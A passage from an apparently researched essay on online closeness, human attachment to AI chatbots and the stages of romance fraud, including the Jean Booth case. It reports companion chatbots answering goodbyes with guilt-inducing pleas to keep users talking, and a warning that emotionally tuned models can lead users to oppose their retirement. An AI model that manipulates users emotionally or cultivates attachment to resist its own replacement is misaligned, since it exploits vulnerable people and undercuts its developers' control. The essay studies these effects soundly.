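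The other features of the procedure mattered little. In a second experiment with 71 pairs, students grew just as close when they disagreed on important issues, and telling them that they would probably like each other made no difference. In a third, with 69 pairs, mentioning closeness in the instructions made no overall difference, which suggests that the students were not simply reporting what they thought the experimenters wanted. However, introverts became less close than extraverts unless the instructions made closeness the goal.

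Aron and colleagues also compared these ratings with those of 296 other students, who had used the circles to describe the closest relationship in their lives. Participants in the procedure averaged 3.82 and the other students 4.65. About 30% of the other students rated their closest relationship lower than the average participant rated someone they had met 45 minutes earlier. The comparison may be misleading because, as Aron and colleagues acknowledge, people may use a scale differently when rating a laboratory partner than when rating a husband or a best friend.

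The researchers wanted the procedure to produce a temporary feeling of closeness, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Fast Tracking Intimacy* quotes their view that it probably doesn't create loyalty, dependence or commitment. One pair from an earlier, longer version did get married. For most people, attachment presumably takes repeated contact, which a daily correspondence provides.

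The original pairs sat face to face, so the result doesn't by itself show that text would be enough. Swerbenski (2024) adapted the procedure for the internet and tried it on 131 pairs of children aged 9 to 13, adding a game they played together. These pairs felt closer, and were keener to stay in touch, than pairs who did similar activities without the disclosure or the teamwork. *Closeness and other affiliative outcomes generated from the Fast Friends procedure* found no difference between video chat and meeting in person. Researchers have since tried the procedure with AI partners.

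Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Not such fast friends?* that the limits of text may get in the way of the disclosure and responsiveness that intimate conversation depends on. There is some evidence for this. Strangers who ask and answer personal questions by text feel closer than strangers who make small talk by text, but only about as close as strangers who make small talk in person.

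In *Digital connection, real bonding* (2025), people who wrote to each other online for less than five minutes felt closer than those who wrote about the same topics alone, whether the topics were abstract or concrete. Apparently, getting a reply is enough for people to start feeling close, before anyone reveals anything personal.

### What happens when correspondents meet

If text lets people idealise each other, meeting should bring some disappointment. In a study published online in 2019, Antheunis, Schouten and Walther tested this at a speed-dating event with 39 people, who formed 95 pairings. Each pair talked for about three minutes, by text or by video, and then met in person. People liked each other more as company after texting than after a video call, and this advantage lasted through the meeting. Romantic attraction, however, declined once they met. Scott and Fullwood (2020), in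 *Does recent research evidence support the hyperpersonal model of online impression management?*, count the study as support for the hyperpersonal model. But three minutes of text gives people little time to idealise each other, so the experiment is better evidence about first impressions than about courtship.

Studies of real online daters are closer to the case of Maria and Tom. Liesel Sharabi and John Caughlin found in 2017 that attraction tended to fall after a first date. In a survey that Artemio Ramirez and colleagues published in 2015, people who met after a fairly short time online tended to judge the meeting more favourably than those who waited longer. Long online courtships may give people more time to idealise each other. The delay is not necessarily the cause, though, because daters who postpone a meeting may also be more anxious, for example, or have more to hide.

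A photograph, like a meeting, can reduce affection between people who know each other through text. Walther, Slovacek and Tidwell found in 2001 that showing people their partners' pictures reduced affection in online teams that had worked together for a long time. In other experiments, though, seeing the other person helped. Susan Sprecher had pairs of strangers talk twice, the second time always by video. After the first conversation, pairs who had used text liked each other less than the other pairs did, but they caught up after the second.

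These results are compatible if seeing someone pulls an impression back towards what it would have been in person. After a few minutes of text, people know too little about each other and their liking rises when they learn more, whereas after months they may think too highly of each other and like each other less once they meet. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies used different people and different measures. Reints and Wickelgren (2019) also note in *From Texting to Tangible* that few researchers have examined what happens when online correspondents meet.

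If this reading is correct, an idealised impression should last longest when the two people never see each other. That would give a fraudster a reason to avoid meetings besides hiding a false identity.

### Where the evidence goes against the model

In their review, Scott and Fullwood conclude that the hyperpersonal model still holds in many situations, especially for text alone, but they find four areas where the evidence doesn't support it.

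People have time to polish their messages but often don't. Spelling mistakes in dating profiles make the writer seem less attractive and less intelligent, and text-speak makes people seem less competent without making them more likeable.

Self-disclosure is a more serious problem because the model relies on it heavily. Experiments often find more disclosure by text than in person, but surveys don't. One meta-analysis found no difference between online and face-to-face disclosure. Another found more disclosure in person, particularly of intimate matters, and more by video than by text. Many people in the second analysis already knew each other offline and used several channels, so its findings apply less to strangers who have only text. But in several experiments, strangers who got acquainted in person liked each other more and felt closer than those who did so by text.

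Scott and Fullwood also argue that a model designed for text applies poorly to photographs and video, which restore many of the signals that text removes. People are often bad at choosing pictures of themselves. Facebook users who post selfies seem less trustworthy and more narcissistic than those photographed by other people.

Their last objection is that correspondents now have other sources of information. A social media page shows what a person's friends write about them, and readers give this more weight because the person can't easily control it. In an experiment Walther describes, people looked at invented Facebook profiles in which the owner and the owner's friends disagreed about how attractive the owner was. The participants' ratings followed the friends' comments more than the owner's claims. Readers also have prejudices that a writer can't overcome by editing. For example, stories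 of heavy drinking improved people's opinion of men and lowered their opinion of women.

The last two objections limit where the model applies, and they matter less for people who share no friends and exchange only text. The findings on disclosure and liking count against the model's boldest claim, that text can bring people closer than meeting does. In an experiment that may explain why the results vary, Antheunis, Valkenburg and Peter assigned 81 mixed-sex pairs to talk by text, by text with video, or in person. The text pairs asked more personal questions and disclosed more, and both increased attraction, but overall they liked each other no more than the other pairs did. Text may increase closeness through disclosure while reducing it in other ways.

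Maria could become fond of Tom through text even if text doesn't bring people closer than meeting in person does. Most of the evidence supports the weaker claim that text can make people close, including experiments in which meeting in person worked better. The comparison with meeting in person also matters less for Maria, because on most evenings her alternative to Tom's messages is no conversation at all.

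### How many relationships begin online

Relationships now often begin online. The sociologist Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues found that about 39% of heterosexual American couples who got together in 2017 had met online. The share is smaller among all couples, because many met before online dating was common. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, one in ten American adults with a partner had met them through a dating site or app, as had one in five of those under 30.

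In a Pew survey published in 2015, 57% of American teenagers said they had made a new friend online, but only 20% had ever met an online friend in person, so most of those with online friends knew them only remotely.

People who live with someone they met online have had plenty of chances to discover a false identity, so the figures for couples represent a very large number of correspondents who were broadly who they said they were. These figures can't show what share of all online contacts are honest, because a survey of couples leaves out people whose correspondent vanished or turned out to be a fraud. The teenagers' friendships were probably mostly honest too, but most of the teenagers had not checked in person.

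## Do people bond with a machine as they do with a person?

Maria knows Tom only through text, and computers now write as fluently as people do. If Tom turned out to be a large language model, Maria's fondness for him would still be real. She might even have grown fond of him if she had known this from the start. Researchers separate the two cases by varying the source label, which is what they tell a person, truthfully or not, about whether their partner is a human or an AI.

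### ELIZA and polite computer users

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by picking out a key word in what the user typed and turning the sentence into a question. People confided in the program even though it understood nothing. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Researchers now call the tendency to attribute human qualities to simple programs the ELIZA effect.

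In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University found similar behaviour towards computers that were not designed to seem human. In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They rated it more favourably when they entered their ratings on that computer than on a different one, much as people are kinder about a colleague's work to the colleague's face. Yet they denied that they would be polite to a machine. Nass concluded that people apply social rules to computers automatically, without believing that computers have feelings.

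People may treat ordinary machines less socially than they once did. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites newer evidence that desktop computers are now too mundane for people to treat them socially. People are much more likely to treat a chatbot socially, because it responds to what they have just said.

### Can people tell that they are writing to an AI?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each judge chatted with both partners at once for up to five minutes. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games. They took Meta's Llama 3.1 for the human in 56%, close to the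 50% expected from guessing.

Both models had instructions describing the sort of person they should play. With only a minimal instruction to pass as human, their scores fell to 36% and 38%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. This is only a modest obstacle for anyone who wants to deceive people, since a human can write the character description for the model.

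More time didn't help the judges. In a second study, 205 people had to keep talking for 15 minutes, and they took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games and Llama in 56%, the same as before. Judges did better against ELIZA, which Jones and Bergen included to check that people were paying attention. They took it for the human in 23% of the short games and 17% of the long ones.

Judges mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, which models can imitate easily because they have learned from a lot of writing about human experience. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for making a chatbot ignore its instructions. Few did either, and hardly anyone would do so with a friend. Judges who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than the rest.

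Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. They were comparing each partner with their own ideas of a person and a machine, so a program can beat a real human by seeming closer to their idea of a person. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar result in Finland, where a leading model passed partly because judges underestimated how well an AI could handle Finnish language and culture. Judges may improve as they learn what models can do.

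Results depend on the format as well. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players correctly guessed which it was in 68% of all games and 60% of games against bots. A machine that communicates only by text also avoids being identified by its voice. Voice still gave machines away in early 2026, when people in *Human or Machine?* (2026) correctly judged about 84% of spoken dialogues between a human and a machine.

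The researchers had also warned these judges that a machine might be present, an advantage Maria lacks. Without such a warning, people may not consider the possibility. In a German experiment on closeness, researchers told 359 people that they were chatting live with another student. Every reply had been written beforehand, about half of them by an AI, but only six people voiced doubts.

### Fifteen minutes of personal questions

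That experiment was part of the most direct comparison so far of how close people feel to a human and to an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 492 university students aged 18 to 35. For about 15 minutes, each participant worked through a text version of the Fast Friends procedure, answering each question and then reading a partner's answer. The researchers added random delays so that the partner seemed to be typing.

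The human answers came from six young people picked at random from 20 volunteers, who had answered the questions in a laboratory, expecting to swap answers with someone else in the room. The AI answers came from PaLM 2, a Google model, in February 2024. The researchers asked it in one sentence to invent six students and answer for them, and did not tell it to be warm or open. The human and AI partners had the same names, ages, home towns and subjects.

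The researchers ran two studies, each with a 2 × 2 design, in which they varied two things independently to create four groups. In the first, all 322 participants believed their partner was human. The answers came from either a human or the AI, and the questions were either small talk or "deep talk", such as describing a treasured memory. The second study used only deep talk, and varied who had written the answers and whether the label was "human" or "AI". It reused the first study's 164 deep-talk participants and added 170 who saw the AI label. Some of those 170 therefore read human answers that they thought came from a machine.

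Participants rated closeness on a nine-point scale of overlapping circles. The last row of the table is calculated from the averages Kleinert and colleagues published.

| Label | Questions | Human answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Human | Deep talk | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| AI | Deep talk | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

In deep talk, participants who believed their partner was human felt closer to the AI than to actual humans, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. In small talk, the human answers produced more closeness, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted that people would feel closer to humans, especially in deep talk.

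Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to self-disclosure, which they measured with software that counts words about oneself, emotions and other people. The AI's deep-talk answers scored 38.0 and the human answers 32.3, though the answers were of similar length. Participants felt closer to partners whose answers scored higher, and used slightly more of these words themselves when their partner did. People hold back with strangers, who may react badly or misuse what they are told, but a model answering as an invented student can produce a touching memory without that risk.

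This explanation is plausible but not proven. The researchers did not vary disclosure separately, so the AI's answers may have been more appealing for some other reason, such as better writing. A partner's score explained only about 6% of the variation in closeness, and there were just 12 deep-talk partners to compare. Participants' own disclosure did not significantly predict how close they felt, although earlier research found that people come to like those they confide in.

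The human partners may also have been worse at building closeness than people usually are. When Aron and colleagues had real pairs ask each other personal questions, they grew much closer than pairs who made small talk. In Kleinert and colleagues' study, the human answers to personal questions produced no more closeness than small talk did. The people who wrote those answers had been told to be quick and could not respond to anything the participant said. Kleinert and colleagues accept that humans actively trying to build a relationship might do better.

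In the second study, participants who saw the AI label averaged 3.72 for closeness, compared with 4.17 for those who saw the human label. Both groups read the same sets of answers, so the label made the difference. Participants who saw the AI label also wrote less, about 182 words compared with 198, and people who wrote less felt less close. Even so, the AI-label group felt clearly closer at the end of the conversation than at the start.

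The article's full title says that the AI did better "only when labelled as human", which is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The averages suggest that the label hurt AI answers more than human ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The averages also suggest that an openly labelled AI, at about 3.7, did nearly as well as an openly labelled human, at 3.85.

Other experiments disagree about whether the label matters. Kleinert and colleagues cite work by Yidan Yin and others in which people read replies to an account of an emotional situation and preferred the AI-written ones until they learned that an AI had written them. But in *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2026), 307 people read a possible partner's answers to ten personal questions, all written by an AI, and the label made no significant difference to closeness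 or romantic interest. How good and how human the answers seemed did make a difference. A label effect as small as Kleinert's, about a quarter of a standard deviation, could easily appear in one study of this size and not in another.

All the participants in the German study were students without mental health problems, so it left out many of the people who might be most drawn to an AI. PaLM 2 was already outdated when the article appeared, and today's models would probably do better. A live model could also respond to what a participant had just written, which matters because feeling understood is central to intimacy. The study's findings cover closeness but not trust, because 47% of participants sent the maximum amount in a trust game with their partner, which left too little variation for the researchers to compare the groups.

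### Liking, wanting more and being better off

Fifteen minutes is too short to show whether people become attached. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

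Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship by using a steering vector. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another list that researchers add to them to push the replies towards some trait. Here the trait was "relationship-seeking", which covered humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. The researchers added the vector to Llama 3.1 or subtracted it, at different strengths, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

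Their main finding was that liking an AI, wanting more of it and benefiting from it came apart.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to four points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen slightly and ratings of the cold ones had risen.

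Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Those with a relationship-seeking AI scored about six points higher, and also about six points higher on interest in having an AI companion in future. Sadness rose over the month in every group, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

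Relationship-seeking AI lifted people's mood slightly straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. It made no detectable difference to loneliness, social connection, anxiety, depression or general wellbeing. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, apparently because the political conversations helped a little rather than because the personal ones did harm.

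People also felt less understood by the AI over the weeks, even though they grew sadder at parting from it. In a good friendship, the excitement fades while the sense of being understood usually grows. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the AI more while liking it less. Trends measured over only four weeks are noisy, so some people would fall into this group by chance, and comparing groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also personal, one more did for every 11 people.

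People liked the moderately relationship-seeking versions most and grew most attached to them, while the warmest version put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They found that models were becoming more relationship-seeking, and that the typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the level with the strongest effects. Developers often train models on what people prefer in single conversations, when a warm manner appeals most.

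The effects were moderate, and on average people still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend. But the researchers had assigned them the AI, and they used it for a few minutes a day. People who seek out an AI companion and talk to it for hours may respond more strongly.

### Attachment to companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is one that people use as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its makers intended that. In Kirk's sample, 33% of people had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and 4% of the whole sample did so daily. Most of the users turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than products designed for companionship.

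De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that people's bonds with AI companions meet the usual tests of attachment. Users stay close to the companion, miss it when it is gone, turn to it for comfort and, on weaker evidence, draw confidence from it elsewhere in life. In one study, users of Replika, a companion app, said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users, asked a similar question, ranked the chatbot below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet. The Replika users had chosen the app and stayed with it, so their answers are weak evidence of how an average person would respond.

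A person's own habits also seem to matter. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 users of AI companions and then had 110 of them talk once a week to a chatbot with no designed personality. By the third week, participants' views of this chatbot had begun to converge on their views of their own companion. They could evidently recreate some of what they valued in their companion with another machine.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people talk to what they knew were chatbots. Participants saw friendlier chatbots as more human and felt closer to them, while greater capability mainly increased trust. A person's fondness for a chatbot may therefore not match their willingness to follow its advice.

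The evidence on whether AI companions help people is mixed. De Freitas reports experiments in which talking to one temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, but the relief did not build up over a week. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations donated by 110 users. They found behaviour linked to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking reassurance, in 63% of the conversations and visible harm in 10.5%. Most people who rely emotionally on a companion therefore show no obvious harm in their chats, though chats would not reveal every kind of harm.

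Companies can also use the bond to keep people talking. De Freitas describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which had chatbots that answered a goodbye with guilt-inducing messages or pleas to stay. In an experiment, such replies made people stay in the conversation longer, a small act of compliance with a program.

### The protests over GPT-4o

People reacted much more strongly in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to an older model, GPT-4o. Thousands posted complaints and petitions within hours, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days.

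*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from a nine-day period. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some users had named it, and one regretted not having had a chance to say goodbye. Users generally knew it was a machine. One wrote that it was "not just LLM, code to me", which implies that the user knew it was code.

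People had other motives besides attachment. Posts complaining about the loss of a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights, but no more likely to express grief. Many people were defending a product they had paid for, as customers do when a company changes a favourite recipe. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still a large number of people, and free users could not choose it. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users were planning street demonstrations, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described others trying to recreate the model themselves. The petition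 *Save GPT-4o* (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve it and listed "companions" among its signatories. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed 6,262 of about 57,000 posts as being about collective action.

The campaign shows that some people will spend time and effort to protect a system they know to be artificial, and that a company may partly give way. It doesn't show that they would do whatever the system asked. These studies give no sign that GPT-4o organised the protests, and the protesters also stood to benefit from what they wanted. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. That could happen without the model intending it, because people defend what they are attached to.

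### Does an honest label protect people?

This evidence could mean that people are safe as long as they know they are dealing with a machine. In the German study, the AI label made people write less and feel less close. In Yin's work, it reversed their preference for the AI's replies. A truthful label would also discredit most of the stories that romance fraud depends on. If Maria knew that Tom was a program, she would not expect to marry him or believe that a thief had taken his wallet.

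Alternatively, a label may only weaken the bond, and for affection this reading fits the evidence better. In the German study, closeness rose by 1.21 points during deep talk under the human label and by 1.03 under the AI label. More than half of the final gap between the groups existed before the personal questions began. The AI label made people feel less close at the start, but their closeness then grew almost as fast. Kirk's participants grew sadder at parting over a month in which they always knew they were talking to an AI, and the people who mourned GPT-4o had known what it was for longer.

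People who know they are talking to a machine may not keep that in mind. For *Generative Confidants* (2026), Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine collected diaries, chats and interviews from 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support. Their trust grew as the AI became familiar and as they felt in control of the conversation. The AI's personal, positive language seemed to make them less likely to remember that it was a machine. If Levine is right about the truth default, labelling the AI as a machine does little good once people have stopped thinking about the label.

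So a label does much more to prevent false beliefs about who is writing than to prevent attachment. Its effect on compliance is largely unknown, because the trust game in the German study could not distinguish between the groups. Disclosure laws can require honest companies to add a label, but a fraudster has every reason to leave it off, and without one, Jones and Bergen's judges could not tell which writer was the machine.

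These experiments also don't show how long the label's effect lasts. Kleinert and colleagues varied the label but stopped after 15 minutes, while Kirk and colleagues continued for a month but told all participants they were talking to an AI. A month-long trial that varied the label could show whether the gap between a hidden AI and an open one grows or disappears over time.

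## How does an online relationship turn affection into payment?

Affection for someone known only online usually costs nothing, but in romance fraud the false lover asks for money once the victim cares enough to send it. Researchers know about this process mostly from victims' accounts. They agree fairly well on what happens, but have weaker evidence for why it works.

### The stages of romance fraud

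The most widely used description comes from the psychologist Monica Whitty. For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 people, almost all in Britain, who had fallen for a false lover online. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000, and four had lost nothing but still felt victimised. The relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years. Whitty divided the process into seven stages:

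1. A person hopes to find an ideal partner.
2. The person comes across a profile that seems to fit.
3. The fraudster builds closeness and trust through frequent contact, which Whitty calls grooming.
4. The fraudster asks for money.
5. The requests continue until the victim runs out of money, leaves or learns the truth.
6. In a few cases, the fraudster presses a victim who has no money left to perform sexual acts on a webcam.
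7. The victim falls for a second fraud.

The number of stages is somewhat arbitrary. Whitty uses five in *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam*, and other researchers have used as many as 16. In *Love as Bait*, Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025) combined 50 studies, including ten earlier models, into nine "scenes", adding the fraudster's preparations, the choice of a target and the move from a dating site to private messages. They stress that the order isn't fixed. When a victim has doubts, the fraudster often stops asking for money and goes back to courtship, as Whitty had also noticed.

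Almost none of this evidence is experimental. *Tainted Love* (Bilz, Shepherd and Johnson, 2023) reviewed 44 studies of romance fraud and lists only one experiment, which had 12 participants. Researchers could not ethically court people for months and then take their savings, so the psychological explanations rest on experiments about other things, usually with small stakes, and on victims' memories of why they paid. Those memories can show that a victim felt indebted or rushed, but not that the feeling caused the payment.

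### From a profile to the first payment

All of Whitty's interviewees were looking for a partner and described the profile as close to their ideal. For the women, the invented man always held a position of authority, such as an army general or a successful businessman. Text then helped them idealise him further.

People who meet on a dating website usually arrange to see each other within weeks. A fraudster who claims to live abroad has an excuse to write for months. In Whitty's cases, messages every morning and evening became part of the victim's day. One woman talked to her correspondent for about two hours a night, said she came to live for his morning e-mail, and described this as an addiction. Whitty takes the comparison seriously, though missing someone who hasn't written is also an ordinary part of being in love.

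Some fraudsters send presents, and people tend to return favours. In a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Dennis Regan, people bought about twice as many raffle tickets from a stranger who had earlier given them a soft drink. But gifts mattered in only a couple of Whitty's cases. One woman began sending money after she received an enormous box of flowers, two boxes of chocolates and a teddy bear. She may have felt obliged to give something back, but the delivery also persuaded a sceptical friend that the man was genuine, so it may have worked as evidence rather than as a favour.

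The first request is often small, perhaps for a gift or a little money. Agreeing to it can make a person more likely to agree to a larger one later. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, and usually explain it by people's wish to act consistently. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser phoned Californian housewives and asked some of them a few questions about soap. Days later, they asked whether a team of men could spend two hours in their home listing the household products. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call. Later studies have mostly found smaller effects.

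Freedman and Fraser chose at random who received the small request, so the request itself must have made people more likely to agree to the larger one. In a fraud, a small request also shows the fraudster who is willing to pay. If Maria lends Tom $50 and later sends him $5,000, the first loan may have made her more generous, or she may have been generous all along. The fraudster profits either way, and victims' accounts don't show which explanation is right.

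Opening with a large request can also work. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two hours taking young offenders to the zoo. Half of those who had just refused to volunteer every week for two years agreed, compared with 17% of those who heard only the smaller request. Whitty sees the same technique in the case of a man whose correspondent asked for £2,000 for an air fare and settled for half. But the man says he sent half because he didn't have the rest, so he had hardly refused the larger request.

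Other fraudsters claim an emergency the first time they ask for money. One of Whitty's interviewees had been writing for about a month to a man who had never asked her for anything. He then appeared online begging for help, and she sent more than £90,000 over a weekend. An emergency leaves little time to check the story or ask a friend. It also makes refusal seem heartless, because the money is typically for something decent people help with, such as a hospital bill. Most victims expected to get the money back.

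Knowing about such frauds only partly protected people. One man broke off contact after two weeks, when his correspondent claimed to be on a business trip to Nigeria and to need money. As he told Whitty about this, it became clear that another fraudster was still deceiving him. This second fraudster had waited more than a year before asking for anything, which the man took as a sign that the relationship was real.

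### Why people keep paying

A victim who has paid once has something to lose by stopping. People often persist with a plan because of what they have already spent on it, even when they can't recover the money, which economists call the sunk-cost effect. In a 1985 study by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, a theatre gave discounts to randomly chosen season-ticket buyers. Those who had paid full price attended about 4.1 plays in the first half of the season, compared with 3.3 for those with a discount, although they held the same tickets. The difference disappeared in the second half. In a fraud, each new payment adds a new sunk cost. Whitty also found the effect in her interviews, but the victims she spoke to were usually trying to save the relationship rather than the money.

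Whitty also draws on the near-win, an idea from gambling research. A gambler who gets two matching symbols out of three may keep playing because the prize seems close. Similarly, her interviewees bought plane tickets for lovers who then supposedly had an accident on the way to the airport. AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes a woman who waited at home in her best dress for a man who had said he was flying in to meet her. The next day a "lawyer" rang to say that the man was in jail and needed $20,000 for bail. The comparison with gambling is Whitty's interpretation, and nobody has tested it on victims of fraud.

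Many of the victims asked for proof, and received forged boarding passes and official letters. One woman wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline. When she asked him, he said that a Nigerian ambassador was involved in his work, and she accepted this. Whitty explains her response by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs, which people can relieve by explaining one of them away. The theory describes what the woman did, but it is less good at predicting who will do it, since some of the people who lost no money met similar contradictions and became suspicious.

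Friends could have settled many of these doubts, and most of Whitty's interviewees had a friend or relative who told them it was a fraud. Fraudsters often prepare for this. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan report that fraudsters ask victims to keep the relationship secret, and sometimes demand that victims account for the time they spend with other people. Isolation probably matters a great deal, because it cuts off the outside evidence that usually exposes a lie. However, the evidence that it matters comes entirely from accounts of real cases, in which cause and effect are hard to separate. A victim may lose touch with her friends because the fraudster turns her against them or because she is tired of their warnings, or she may have had few friends to begin with.

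Some victims keep paying after they discover the fraud. A fraudster may pose as a police officer who can recover the money for a fee, or sell the victim's details to other criminals. One of Whitty's interviewees had fallen for more than 40 false lovers. Some fraudsters admit the deception but say they have since really fallen in love, which offers the victim a way to keep the relationship. *Romance Scams* cites interviews in which most victims had trouble separating the criminal from the invented lover, even after they knew the truth. Most also found losing the relationship more upsetting than losing the money.

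### The case of Jean Booth

A recent case shows how much a victim can know and still pay. Associated Press journalists followed an American, Jean Booth, for a year and reviewed more than 10,000 of her messages. Fortune published their account as *'I want to cry, I want to vomit'* (2026).

In January 2025 Booth was 43, recently divorced and new to Maryland, where she had just lost her job. A man calling himself Donnie, supposedly a paratrooper serving abroad, wrote to her on a dating site. They never met or spoke by phone. Over 237 days they exchanged 10,449 messages, about 44 a day, and she sent him more than $90,000.

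Most of the processes Whitty describes appear in the messages. On 23 March Donnie told Booth he would be home on 1 April, and she burst into tears. Six hours later he asked for $3,500 for a child's school fees, and she agreed at once. When her sisters and friends warned her about him, he said they had supported her unhappy marriage, and she began to avoid them. When she doubted him herself, he became angry and called it a failure of trust. She usually apologised, and after one early quarrel she also sent $7,800.

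This treatment made distrust feel like a fault. The experiments by Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggested that people will make a losing bet on a stranger to avoid showing distrust. Booth was under a much stronger form of the same pressure, because she felt that she owed Donnie her belief since she loved him.

Her reasons for doubt accumulated quickly, as the table shows.

| When (2025) | Reason for doubt | What Booth did |
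|---|---|---|
| Late March | He wanted money for repairs to a house they would share, but would not give her its address | Sent $7,600 |
| Early April | He missed his return date, then said he had been locked up for punching an officer | Sent $3,000 |
| 23–24 April | She found his photographs on a stranger's Facebook page, and he would not send a new one with the time on it | Sent about $9,000 |
| 26 April | She met another woman who believed he was her partner | Told him off, but did not block him |
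| May to June | She had reported him to the police and joined a support group for victims, and he missed another return date | Sent $5,000 |
| August | He failed to arrive again, and she knew "somewhere in the back of her mind" that he did not exist | Sent $5,000 |

The fraud came closest to ending after 26 April, when Booth met a woman named Elizabeth by driving to an address that Donnie had once given her for a payment. Elizabeth had emptied her own savings for him and was unknowingly passing on money from Booth. The two women compared notes for several days, and Booth resisted Donnie's pleas. Then another fraudster targeted Elizabeth, who changed her telephone number and stopped messaging. Booth didn't know why, began to wonder whether Elizabeth had been a victim at all, and started paying again.

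By then she had more at stake than money, because if Donnie was deceiving her, she had lost her home for nothing. He had asked her to live with him, so she had not looked for a new home in April, and she later sent him money that she needed for rent.

### Does a victim have to believe?

By the summer, Booth no longer assumed that Donnie was telling the truth. She had seen an apparent motive to lie, facts that contradicted the story and warnings from other people, which are three of Levine's triggers for suspicion. She had also investigated and found excellent evidence against the story. The truth default therefore can't explain why she paid him in August, though it may explain why she answered him in January.

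Booth might have been gambling. Whitty cites research by Stephen Lea and colleagues on other kinds of fraud, which found that some victims suspected a trick but paid in case the prize was real. If Booth thought there was one chance in ten that Donnie existed and that $5,000 would bring him home, paying would make sense to her as long as having him home was worth more than $50,000. Each missed arrival should have lowered her estimate of the odds, but as she lost her home and saw less of her friends, the life he promised became worth more to her by comparison.

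This probably makes her decisions look more calculated than they were. She may have paid partly from guilt, since Donnie had told her he might die abroad and it would be her fault. She may also have paid to postpone grief. Ally Armeson, who runs a charity that has worked with 880 victims of online crime, compares the victims to prisoners who can see the bars but think the desert outside is worse. On that view, a payment keeps the relationship going for another week.

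Booth later grew close to a second man, who had admitted when she challenged him that he was a Nigerian posing as an Englishman. They messaged daily and then had video calls. In October he asked for money to buy shoes that he planned to sell, and she sent him $400. She knew he had lied for a living, but she had forgiven him and thought he was now being honest, which he may have been. Her payment is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that people will pay someone they disbelieve.

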